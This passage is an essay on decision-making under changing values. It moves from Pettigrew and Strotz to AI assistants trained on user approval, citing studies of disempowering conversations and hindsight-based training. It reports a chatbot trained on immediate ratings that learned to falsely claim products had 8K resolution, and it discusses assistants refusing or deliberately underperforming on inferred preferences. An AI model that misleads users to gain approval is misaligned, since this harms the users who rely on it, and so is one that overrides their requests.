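The last of these answers appeals to an objective standard. On this view, someone who gives up music for physics has changed their mind about which life is really better. Later values are then evidence about the truth, and officials should treat them like any other expert opinion, but the strength of that evidence depends on its source. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. You are one of ten people judging whether a series of claims are true. Each time, nine are right and one, who could be anyone, is wrong. You judge a claim to be true, so you are 90 per cent confident in it. Then you ask one other person,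 who disagrees. One of you must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so your confidence should fall to 50 per cent.

If the public will turn against Replace after years of using it, that later opinion may be good evidence of this kind. But Pettigrew thinks the objective view requires far too many facts about value. It is plausible that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but much less plausible that there is an objective fact about whether a life among books is better than one in nature, let alone by how much. Similarly, the agency would need there to be a fact about exactly how many days' delay a human hearing is worth.

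### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew calls his own answer the *Aggregate Utility Solution*. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and asks how to combine their values. Economists and philosophers face the same kind of problem when they combine citizens' votes or scientists' forecasts.

Pettigrew objects to having the selves rank the options and vote, because rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too; no single member always gets their way; and the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how members rank those two. Pettigrew is willing to give up the last condition, so Arrow's theorem isn't his main objection.

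Suppose three selves score A at 10, 4 and 7, and B at 1, 5 and 3. A wins on average, 7 to 3. Three other selves score A at 5, 1 and 6, and B at 4, 10 and 4, so B wins 6 to 4. In both groups the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B, so any method that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. In the agency's case, the rankings give even less information, because the present public prefers Replace and the later public prefers Keep, so the vote is tied.

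The selves could instead average their expected utilities, which combine each self's values and beliefs. But people can agree on an option for incompatible reasons. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are considering seeing a film called *Washington*, which may be a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would give the biography 3 and the drama −5, and is 75 per cent sure it is the biography. Noni's tastes and beliefs are the reverse. Each therefore expects going to be worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, more than the 0 they give to staying at home. Averaging their expected utilities favours going, even though their average score for the film will be −1 whichever film it is.

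Pettigrew therefore combines utilities separately from beliefs. For beliefs, he thinks a person should just use their present ones, updated on whatever they know about their other selves' beliefs. Everyone's beliefs aim at the truth, so no self can complain if the decider makes the best use of the evidence. Values have no such common aim, and a self whose values are left out does have a complaint. The value of an act A is

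V(A) = sum of P(S, if A) × [α₁U₁(A and S) + … + αₙUₙ(A and S)]

where P is the decider's present probability for each state of the world S, the Us are the utilities of the selves who exist in that state, and the αs are their weights, which add up to 1. The agency's sum, 10 − 8w, is a simple case with two "selves".

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will value police work at 10. If she chooses conservation, she will still value it at 5. If we ignore her past selves and give her future self weight w and her present self 1 − w, police work is worth 3(1 − w) + 10w, which is more than 5 once w exceeds 2/7. Aneri should therefore join the police even if her future self gets only a third of the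 weight.

The film example also raises a difficulty for Pettigrew, because what Maura and Noni should do depends on how they describe the outing. If they describe it only as "seeing *Washington*", they each score it 1 and should go. If they list the two possible films, they should stay at home. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about. The agency would then have to describe both how fast each service is and whether anyone listens to claimants, but officials can't include a concern nobody has thought of yet.

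In Pettigrew's formula, each self scores only the life it leads. The philosopher Krister Bykvist defended a related idea in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), which Pettigrew considers the closest forerunner of his book. Bykvist's example is someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what it is prudent to do.

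Surprisingly, Pettigrew's theory gives regret no separate weight. Suppose that after Replace, the later public gives Replace a 7 but would give Keep a 9, so it regrets the choice. After Keep, the later public gives Keep a 6 and Replace a 5, so it has no regrets. Of these four scores, the formula uses only the 7 and the 6. Replace is worth 10 − 3w, which is more than 6 for every possible w, even though only Replace leads to regret. On this theory, then, officials should ask how well each public will think of the service it has.

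### Putting different selves on one scale

The average makes sense only if a point means the same to both publics. Economists can measure one person's utilities by offering gambles. They score the worst outcome 0 and the best 10. If the person is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome scores 6. But 0 and 10 are arbitrary, and any other two numbers would represent the same preferences, as long as the best outcome got the higher one.

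This matters a lot once there are two people or two selves. Doubling the later public's scores gives Replace 4 and Keep 12. That public's preferences don't change, but Replace now trails by 8 points instead of 4, and the break-even weight falls from a half to a third.

Pettigrew considers several ways to set a common scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining yourself in each person's place and asking whose situation you would prefer. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this for a future self whose values they can barely imagine. Another proposal gives everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best a 1. But then someone could make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself by imagining a worse torture than any he had considered before, because the torture would become the new 0 and the ice cream would move closer to 1.

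A third proposal is to find two outcomes that a person values just as much after the change as before. But there may be no such outcomes once each is described completely. Aneri may think she likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but a complete outcome also includes her job, and she now values every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she did.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in value. Aneri might judge that the value she places on a life in the police has risen by as much as the difference she used to see between two other outcomes. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the zero and the size of a point on her later scale.

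The agency could try something similar. Suppose a claimant remembers that getting her money in a day instead of a month was once worth 8 points to her. If she says her opinion of the automated service has fallen by that much, it has gone from 10 to 2. She has to remember accurately how much she used to care about speed, which is hard after ten years. Still, that is easier than stating the absolute strength of a desire, and researchers could check her memory against a survey she filled in at the start.

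### What could set the weights

Pettigrew finds almost no rational limits on the weights, except that they must add up to one. He offers considerations that people may reasonably use to set them, most of which develop Parfit's idea that we have more reason to care about the selves we are more closely connected to.

Past selves' preferences can earn some weight through the sacrifices those selves made. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide anything partly by what you wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to support the family and gave up her own interests to teach her. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go, and it seems reasonable for her to let that decide the matter. Pettigrew thinks the same can be true of someone whose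 younger self gave up evenings with friends to practise music. He argues that people who justly benefit from such sacrifices sometimes *owe* some weight to what their earlier selves wanted.

Earlier publics might have a similar claim on the agency. Suppose people once made great sacrifices to campaign for every claimant's right to a hearing, and would also have given Replace a 2 and Keep a 6. If their standard has a weight of 0.15 and the shift is certain, Keep wins when the later standard has a weight of only a little more than 0.35.

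Pettigrew suggests giving a future self more weight the more of your memories and beliefs it will share, and the closer its values are to yours now. Arif Ahmed argued in 2018 that weights based on psychological connection lead to irrational choices. You will forget most of this minute within the hour, but a year from now, one more hour will make almost no difference to what you remember of it. The weights therefore fall steeply at first and then level off. As a result, people who use these weights can reverse their ranking of two future options just because time has passed, and someone could charge them for switching back and forth, as Arntzenius's merchant did with the orange juice and coffee.

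Pettigrew accepts that such a person can be exploited but denies that this makes them irrational. They lose money only if someone makes them the right series of offers, and any set of preferences will do badly in some situation. This is a reasonable defence of an ordinary person, who seldom receives such offers. It works less well for an agency, because a contractor that foresees the reversal can write a contract that charges one fee for signing and another for leaving.

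Burri argues that Pettigrew's theory offers little practical guidance because it lets people choose how much weight to give their present and future values. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself to the charitable pension because his present values are closer to him than his later ones. Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but knows she will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better, and notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this. But the theory also allows many other considerations, so Fernanda can't use it to decide what to do until she has settled which of them matter.

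The criticism seems right, and Burri adds that no work in decision theory can do much better. The break-even weight makes the problem more manageable, though. With a 0.7 chance of a shift, officials only need to decide whether the later standard deserves more than 71 per cent of the weight, not defend an exact value of w. People who disagree about whether it deserves 20 or 60 per cent can still agree on Replace.

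### Abhorrent values and easily satisfied ones

Suppose we forecast that in ten years the public will want the agency to turn away claimants with foreign names. Hardly anyone would think that today's officials should move even slightly towards that view. Pettigrew allows that we might give impermissible values a weight of zero. But people today have to decide which values are impermissible, and they will use today's standards. An official who prizes efficiency might dismiss a future wish for human hearings as sentimental. The exclusion is safer if it covers only values that would deny some people basic fair treatment, not every change the present public dislikes.

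Pettigrew is more troubled by what he calls the *Stoic objection*. If later satisfaction counts, people can raise the value of a choice by becoming easier to satisfy. This can happen. He cites research by Bardi and colleagues (2014) as evidence that police training itself changes recruits' values to fit the job, and that the job doesn't merely attract people who already hold those values.

Suppose you live under an oppressive regime and can either resist it or learn to like it. If you resist, life will improve modestly, and your past, present and future selves would all rate the result a 4. If you learn to like the regime, nothing will improve, and your past and present selves would rate that a 2, but your future self would rate it a 9. If all three selves' ratings have equal weight, learning to like oppression scores (2 + 2 + 9) / 3, or about 4.3, which is higher than the 4 for resisting.

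Pettigrew proposes giving the present self more weight than the others, and giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones. If the present self gets 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each, the score for learning to like the regime falls to 3.4, below the score for resisting. A future self who gave the regime a 13 would still reverse that result. But if weight also shrinks as values move further away, a person's enjoyment of oppression counts less the more they would have to change to feel it.

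The same rule would stop the agency from getting much credit for an advertising campaign that taught people to love Replace. But it would also give less weight to a later public that turned against Replace for good reasons, because that public's values would also be far from present ones. How far values have moved is therefore a poor guide unless officials also ask why they moved.

### From one person to a public

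Pettigrew models a person on a group, but his reasons for favouring the present self don't carry over well to a real group. One is that a person forced to give equal weight to a self fifty years away might feel alienated from their own decisions. Pettigrew notes that this complaint is weaker in ethics, where we often expect people to look beyond their own point of view. That expectation applies to officials who decide other people's claims, so they can't give a future claimant less weight just because they don't identify with her.

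His argument for combining values at all is, if anything, stronger for a public. If one member of a group decides for everyone by their own values, the others can complain that this is unfair. Someone who will need the agency in fifteen years can make the same complaint about a decision based only on today's values.

The fair weight is less clear. Officials could give the present and later publics half the weight each, or they could weight each public by the number of people affected. Suppose one million people will claim in the next ten years, before the standard changes, and three million in the thirty years after that. Counting each claimant equally gives the later public a weight, w, of 0.75. With a 0.7 chance of a shift, Replace is worth 7.2 under the first method and 5.8 under the second, while Keep is worth 6 under both. So the choice of method alone could determine which option is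 better.

Counting people seems fairer, because it would be odd for a claimant to matter less just because many others claim in the same period. But it also makes the result depend on claimants thirty years away, whose values are the hardest to predict. Officials should account for this uncertainty by lowering the probability they assign to the shift. Lowering the weight as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

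A changing population also makes it harder to compare scales. Pettigrew's method needs someone who remembers the old standard and now holds the new one. Some claimants will qualify, but a person who turns eighteen after the last caseworker has left will not, because she never held the old standard. Officials would have to compare her scale with other people's, whereas Pettigrew hoped comparisons would be easier within a single life.

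Today's citizens don't all have the same stake either. Suppose one person in eight depends on the agency and gives Replace a 3, while the other seven give it an 11. The average is (7 × 11 + 3) / 8 = 10, the figure in the agency's table. If officials instead give half the weight to the people who depend on the service, because they will have to live with it, the present score falls to (11 + 3) / 2 = 7. With everything else unchanged, Replace leads by only one point today, and the break-even weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Officials who focus on future generations could easily overlook that the choice depends just as much on how they weigh current claimants.

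An irreversible choice also takes options away from later people, no matter how much weight their values received. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) discusses someone who installs an app that will log them off social media after five minutes, because they know they will want to stay longer. If autonomy belongs to each self at a time, the app reduces the later self's autonomy. If it belongs to the whole person, we can still say the person is running their own life. Pettigrew raises this problem but doesn't claim to solve it.

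The second answer is much harder to give on behalf of a public. A claimant who was eight when the officials signed the contract has no earlier self who agreed to it. One could reply that a nation governs itself over time, much as a person does, and that every generation inherits laws it didn't choose. But most laws are easier to repeal than lost caseworkers are to bring back.

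## Which preferences should govern when they reverse only for a time?

Officials may want to keep their caseworkers in autumn, sign for Replace under budget pressure, and want the caseworkers back by spring. Giving weight to their future preferences is little help, because in spring they return to the view they held in autumn. They have to decide whether the view they hold for most of the year should overrule the one they hold when they sign.

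### Why plans reverse

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that someone who makes the best possible plan today generally won't stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. People tend to give an outcome more weight as it gets closer, so they no longer weigh outcomes as they did when they made the plan. If you care about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is your birthday, you may care just as much in June as in August, but if you care because the date is near, you will care more in August.

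Strotz showed that a person will reliably keep to such plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each further year of delay reduces an outcome's weight by the same proportion. But research on animals and people led psychologists to conclude that discounting is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, represents this pattern with a simple formula, now known as the beta-delta model:

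U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what the person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what they get in later periods. δ is the constant part of discounting, and β is an extra reduction that applies equally to all later periods. If β is 1, the person keeps to their earlier plans. Laibson took the formula from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak, who used it to describe how one generation weighs its own consumption against its descendants'.

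Suppose a trainee has to write a report every Tuesday and can let an AI assistant do it. This saves her 4 units of effort that day, but the skill she loses leaves her 6 units worse off the following week. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1.

| When she judges | Calculation | Value of letting the assistant do it |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 | −1 |
| On Tuesday | 4 − 0.5 × 6 | +1 |
| Two weeks later | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 | −1 |

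The formula covers only the present and future, so the last row assumes that she weighs both past outcomes equally. If she counted the lost skill but not the effort she had saved, she would regret every pleasure that had a later downside, including the ones that were worth it.

Kim, the banker who came to wish she had been an activist, had a lasting change of values. The trainee instead goes through the same reversal every week and takes the long view both before and after it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) likewise separates reversals caused by the passing of time from changes due to age or a new generation. It also cites research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak. After a year of letting the assistant write her reports, the trainee might stop caring whether she can write. Her regret would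 then disappear, but only because a temporary reversal had become a lasting change.

### Does the long view have any special authority?

The usual argument for the long view is that the trainee holds it nearly all the time and gives something up to protect it. A better argument is that she partly holds it even on Tuesday, when she most wants to hand over this week's report. She still wants to write next week's report herself, because handing that one over is worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1 to her. If she had to choose on Tuesday between always using the assistant for the next ten weeks and never using it, always using it would be worth 1 + 9 × (−1) = −8, so never using it is better even by the weights she holds when tempted.

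Strotz doubted that any one date's preferences have authority over the rest. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers in which the oldest divides the income from an estate each year, then dies and leaves the next in charge. An outsider can't say which brother's wishes are the family's. It is easy for the trainee to promise on Monday the effort she will have to make on Tuesday, so she may hold the long view more often simply because there are more days when the work is still ahead of her or already done.

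Galperti and Strulovici (2013) go further in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*. They argue that a consistently forward-looking person must care about their overall well-being in every future period, and that anyone who does so is necessarily time-inconsistent. If they are right, a reversal is not in itself a sign of irrationality. But the ten-week calculation doesn't assume that the trainee is irrational, since it uses her own weights. Its weakness is that she rarely gets to choose for ten weeks at once.

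Strotz suggested trusting people to plan their own futures as long as the plan doesn't start for a couple of years, and worrying about choices that bring a benefit now and harm later. The officials could apply this by asking whether they would still choose Replace if both the savings and the redundancies began in three years. If they would, the current budget probably isn't driving their choice. They have more reason to check than the trainee does, because she can still write next Tuesday's report herself, whereas one bad March could be enough for them to disband the caseworkers.

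### Naive and sophisticated choosers

Economists call people *naive* if they don't foresee their own reversals and *sophisticated* if they do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. The person gives half weight to what is one step away and a third to what is two steps away. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

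A naive person buys a gym membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person predicts this and doesn't join, which saves the fee but doesn't get them fit either. Only a person who follows their original plan, whatever they later prefer, gets fit. Skalse and Abate call such a person *resolute*.

Most people can't be resolute just by deciding to be, but they can bind themselves. Strotz called this *precommitment*. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, though he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. On Monday, the trainee would give up to 1 unit to lock the assistant for the next day. Laibson argues that assets such as houses and pensions also bind people, because they are hard to sell on impulse. He warns that financial innovation could leave people worse off by making such wealth easier to spend. An assistant that can take over any task at any moment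 might similarly make it harder for people to keep to their plans to learn.

Precommitment has a drawback when the future is uncertain, and Strotz thought this was why people don't use it more. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) uses this to explain how researchers can tell temptation from uncertainty. People who foresee that they will be tempted value ways to bind themselves, while people who discount the future because they are unsure about it value flexibility. People who don't foresee their temptation are unlikely to pay for either, so someone who never buys a commitment may still be giving in to temptation.

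People can also use the prediction of a lapse as an excuse for it. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White imagines a friend who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away, as if he had no control over it. White thinks people should plan around their flaws but shouldn't use them to get something they ought to give up. An official who says "we always give in by March, so let's sign in October" is more like the gambler than like someone who locks the assistant on a Monday.

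### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Someone with a severe mental illness that comes and goes can make a similar arrangement, called a *Ulysses contract* or self-binding directive. While well, they instruct doctors to treat them during a future crisis even if the patient refuses. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

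In a survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list, 77 per cent of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder endorsed self-binding (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Among the 565 whose written reasons the researchers analysed, 82 per cent endorsed it, and most of these supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. Another 12 per cent rejected it, and two in five of them said that their thinking when unwell is valid.

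Only about 5.6 per cent of the people on the list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Both could have raised support. But many of those who endorsed self-binding knew what they were agreeing to, since 36 per cent of them had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 per cent of those who rejected it.

The Netherlands has had enforceable directives since 2008. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. One patient valued getting help early, because she never became dangerous enough to qualify for compulsory care under the ordinary rules. But the patients had all chosen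 to have a directive and were invited through the professionals, so people who regretted signing one may be missing. Few Dutch patients have completed directives, and doctors rarely use them to provide compulsory care.

There is much less evidence about how people feel after doctors have enforced a directive against them. The closest large studies cover involuntary admission in general, which most patients did not request in advance. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 62.6 per cent of 1,353 patients in ten European countries approved of their admission three months later. Among those whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7 per cent approved. In an English study described in *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, 40 per cent of those interviewed after a year thought their admission had been justified.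 *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which 33 to 81 per cent of patients later saw the admission as justified or the treatment as beneficial.

These figures don't justify assuming that patients will be grateful later. A directive gives a doctor better grounds for treatment, because the patient agreed before the treatment could influence their opinion. That partly answers Rawls's worry about a psychiatrist whose treatment produces the patient's approval.

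Directives are easier to justify when the person can't make a competent decision during the crisis. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that doctors would usually enforce these contracts while the patient is probably still legally competent. The trainee is certainly competent on Tuesday. She knows what she will lose by using the assistant but gives that loss less weight than she did on Monday. If she asks to be let out of her commitment, we have less reason to ignore her than to ignore someone in a manic episode.

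### How software mistakes temptation for preference

Software that learns what people want usually starts with what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, looks for the goals that would best explain someone's behaviour. If it assumes that people choose what they want apart from random mistakes, it will infer that the trainee doesn't care about writing. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, showed that this kind of error can lead software meant to help people to leave them worse off.

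Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for temptation and false beliefs. Its input is a person's route through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. A naive person heads for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop. The model assigns more probability to combinations of tastes, beliefs and discount rates that make the observed route likely.

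In one test, the person ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and that the cafe visit was noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the cafe, because the longer route could be explained as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe.

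This shows that the most frequent choice may not be the preferred one, but both figures are close to 50%. The human judges were guessing about an imaginary person, so their agreement with the model doesn't show that it was right. In another experiment, people who had no background information about the walker explained the route by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation.

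More data will not always show who will regret using the assistant. Suppose a developer knows that the trainee's β is 0.5 and watches her every Tuesday. Using the assistant saves her 4 units of effort but loses her 6 units of skill, so her choice depends on 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. Another trainee saves only 1 unit of effort and loses no skill, so her choice depends on 1 − 0 = 1. The two will use the assistant equally often, but only the first will regret it. The developer could tell them apart by seeing who tries to lock the assistant on Monday. However, Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all the settings they study, some ambiguity of this kind remains even with unlimited data and a known pattern of discounting.

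Online platforms face the problem on a large scale. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to a host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user carries on without thinking. On average, users want 1/(1 − q) items but consume p/(1 − p) more than that.

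Suppose *q* is 0.8, so a user wants five videos. If *p* is 0.5, she watches six. If the platform makes its videos more gripping and *p* rises to 0.8, she watches nine. Suppose also that each video she wants is worth 1.5 to her, and each video she watches takes time worth 1 to her. The value of her visit then falls from 5 × 1.5 − 6 = 1.5 to 5 × 1.5 − 9 = −1.5. The platform records a 50 per cent rise in viewing, until she notices the pattern and deletes her account. The platform in this model aims only to make her happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading her behaviour.

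Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for other evidence. A platform can survey users after long sessions, ask how much time they had wanted to spend, or insert a break and see who leaves. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines choices with ratings. It assumes that both reflect an item's lasting value and its immediate appeal, but that lasting value counts for more in ratings. Its recommender did better than ones that ignored temptation, in simulations and on real film ratings. Recommending only worthy films doesn't work either, because people may not watch them. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

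The assumption about ratings is plausible, but people may also rate a film highly because they would like to be the sort of person who enjoys it. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives another reason for caution. People said that urgency mattered most in deciding whether they wanted AI to draft something for them, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems built on what people said did worse than systems that ignored it. But the study used people's choices as the standard, so it can't show whether people would later endorse those choices. The trainee's choices also depend on effort, and she regrets that they do.

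### When correction becomes paternalism

Suppose an assistant concludes, with the 0.59 probability from the donut example, that a user is giving in to temptation, and starts steering her towards the cafe. If the probability is accurate, about 41 of every 100 such users simply like donuts, and the assistant will misjudge them. Even when it is right that a user is giving in to temptation, steering her assumes that her forward-looking preferences should govern. Kleinberg and colleagues make that assumption openly, treating the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. A developer who builds it into a product decides for every user which preferences should govern.

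The assistant may also lean toward the long term itself. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on choices between sooner and later rewards. It reports that the models that reasoned correctly about time orientation were future-oriented when they were the decision-makers. A user who wants help tonight could therefore get a lecture about her long-term goals that reflects the model's leaning more than her own priorities.

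It is different if the trainee asks the assistant on Monday to refuse her on Tuesday, because the assistant is then only enforcing her own rule. The developer still has to decide how strictly the assistant should enforce it. *SwitchTube* (2026) notes that stricter tools for limiting screen time generally work better, while people easily get around weak ones. But a refusal the trainee could never override would also stop her from using the assistant on a day when she has a fever.

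One solution is to let her cancel the rule with a few hours' notice, so that nobody has to judge whether her reason is good enough. Laibson's model of illiquid savings similarly requires people to begin a sale one period before they get the money. If the delay is long enough that the saved effort no longer feels immediate, using the assistant is worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, and she won't bother to cancel. If she is ill and it would save her 10 units, it is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, so she will cancel.

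When a user hasn't asked for any limit, the assistant can tell her what it has noticed and offer to set one. It would be paternalistic to refuse her request, or to do the task badly on purpose, because of a preference it had only inferred.

The welfare agency could misread its own data in the same way. Suppose it keeps some caseworkers during a trial, and 80 per cent of claimants choose an instant automated decision over a hearing in three weeks. A contractor might cite this as proof that people don't value hearings. The agency could check by asking people which they would want, once before they need to claim and again a few months after the decision. If most want a hearing both times, the 80 per cent may mainly reflect the appeal of an immediate answer. But some of those claimants will have chosen speed because their rent was due, and it would be hard to argue that making them wait for a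 hearing they had declined respects their real preferences.

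## Should an AI assistant serve what users approve now or what they will judge later?

Developers train AI assistants partly on what people think of their answers. That works if people approve at the time of the same answers they will think well of later. But a trainee might let an assistant write her report and wish two weeks later that she had written it herself. There is now some evidence that people also change their judgment in this way after real conversations, though only in a small share of them.

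### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next.

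To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with one of "severe".

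Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common in conversations on personal subjects. It appeared in about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

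To find out whether users minded, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. However, people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and a rating covers the whole conversation, so someone may have liked the friendly tone and hardly noticed the part that worried the researchers. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated an answer that left the decision to them. Still, if users had found this treatment unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower.

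The researchers also looked in the December conversations for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of someone acting against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent love interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once. The researchers' summaries, which paraphrase users, include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

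Signs that someone had adopted false beliefs were more common, appearing in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent). In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most kept believing them and expressed no regret. Among rated conversations, those in which users had adopted false beliefs also received above-average approval. Those in which users had acted against their values received much lower approval than average, but this is unsurprising because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret.

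Serving users' later judgement may not fix every problem with AI assistants. It would do better by someone who came to regret a text message, but not necessarily by someone who approves of a false belief at the time and still approves of it a year later.

A single transcript also can't show whether a user who was content that evening felt differently a month later, or whether they sent the message at all. People who regret taking advice may never come back to say so, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether someone has lost touch with their own values or sensibly wants help. A person who is bad with words may value having an assistant phrase an apology, and the researchers allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A better study would follow the same people for several months, with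 half of them using an assistant that asks for their own view before it gives one.

### Training on hindsight

Developers usually train an assistant on approval through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that this goes wrong when the value of an answer depends on what happens later, because the rater has to guess the outcome and the assistant can influence the guess.

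They distinguish two ways of valuing an answer. In simplified form, these are

foresight value = sum of P(outcome, as the user now believes) × U(outcome)

hindsight value = sum of P(outcome, in a separate simulation) × U(outcome)

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. One that has it is worth 10 to her, and one that lacks it is worth −10. A certain model has a 0.2 chance of having it, but the assistant convinces her the chance is 0.9. Its recommendation has a foresight value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 and a hindsight value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6. An assistant trained on foresight value can raise its score by being more persuasive, while one trained on hindsight value can raise its score only by helping her make a better choice.

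Liang and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate the consequences of the user's decision. The rater sees these consequences before giving a rating. The simulation can be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user, because what it tells her doesn't affect the simulated outcome of her choice.

In the main experiment, a large language model played both the shoppers and the raters. Each shopper chose among three products with eight features that only the chatbot could see. Buying a product that lacked the feature the shopper needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8.

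When the researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' average score fell to −0.71. In one exchange, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the same chatbot was trained on hindsight instead, its satisfaction rating was only 0.41, but the shoppers' average score was 0.18. A company choosing between the two versions by satisfaction would have picked the one that misled its customers. When the chatbot's own small model supplied the simulated outcomes, the average score was still 0.12, so the method doesn't seem to need a very good simulator.

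Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in both ways. Participants received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

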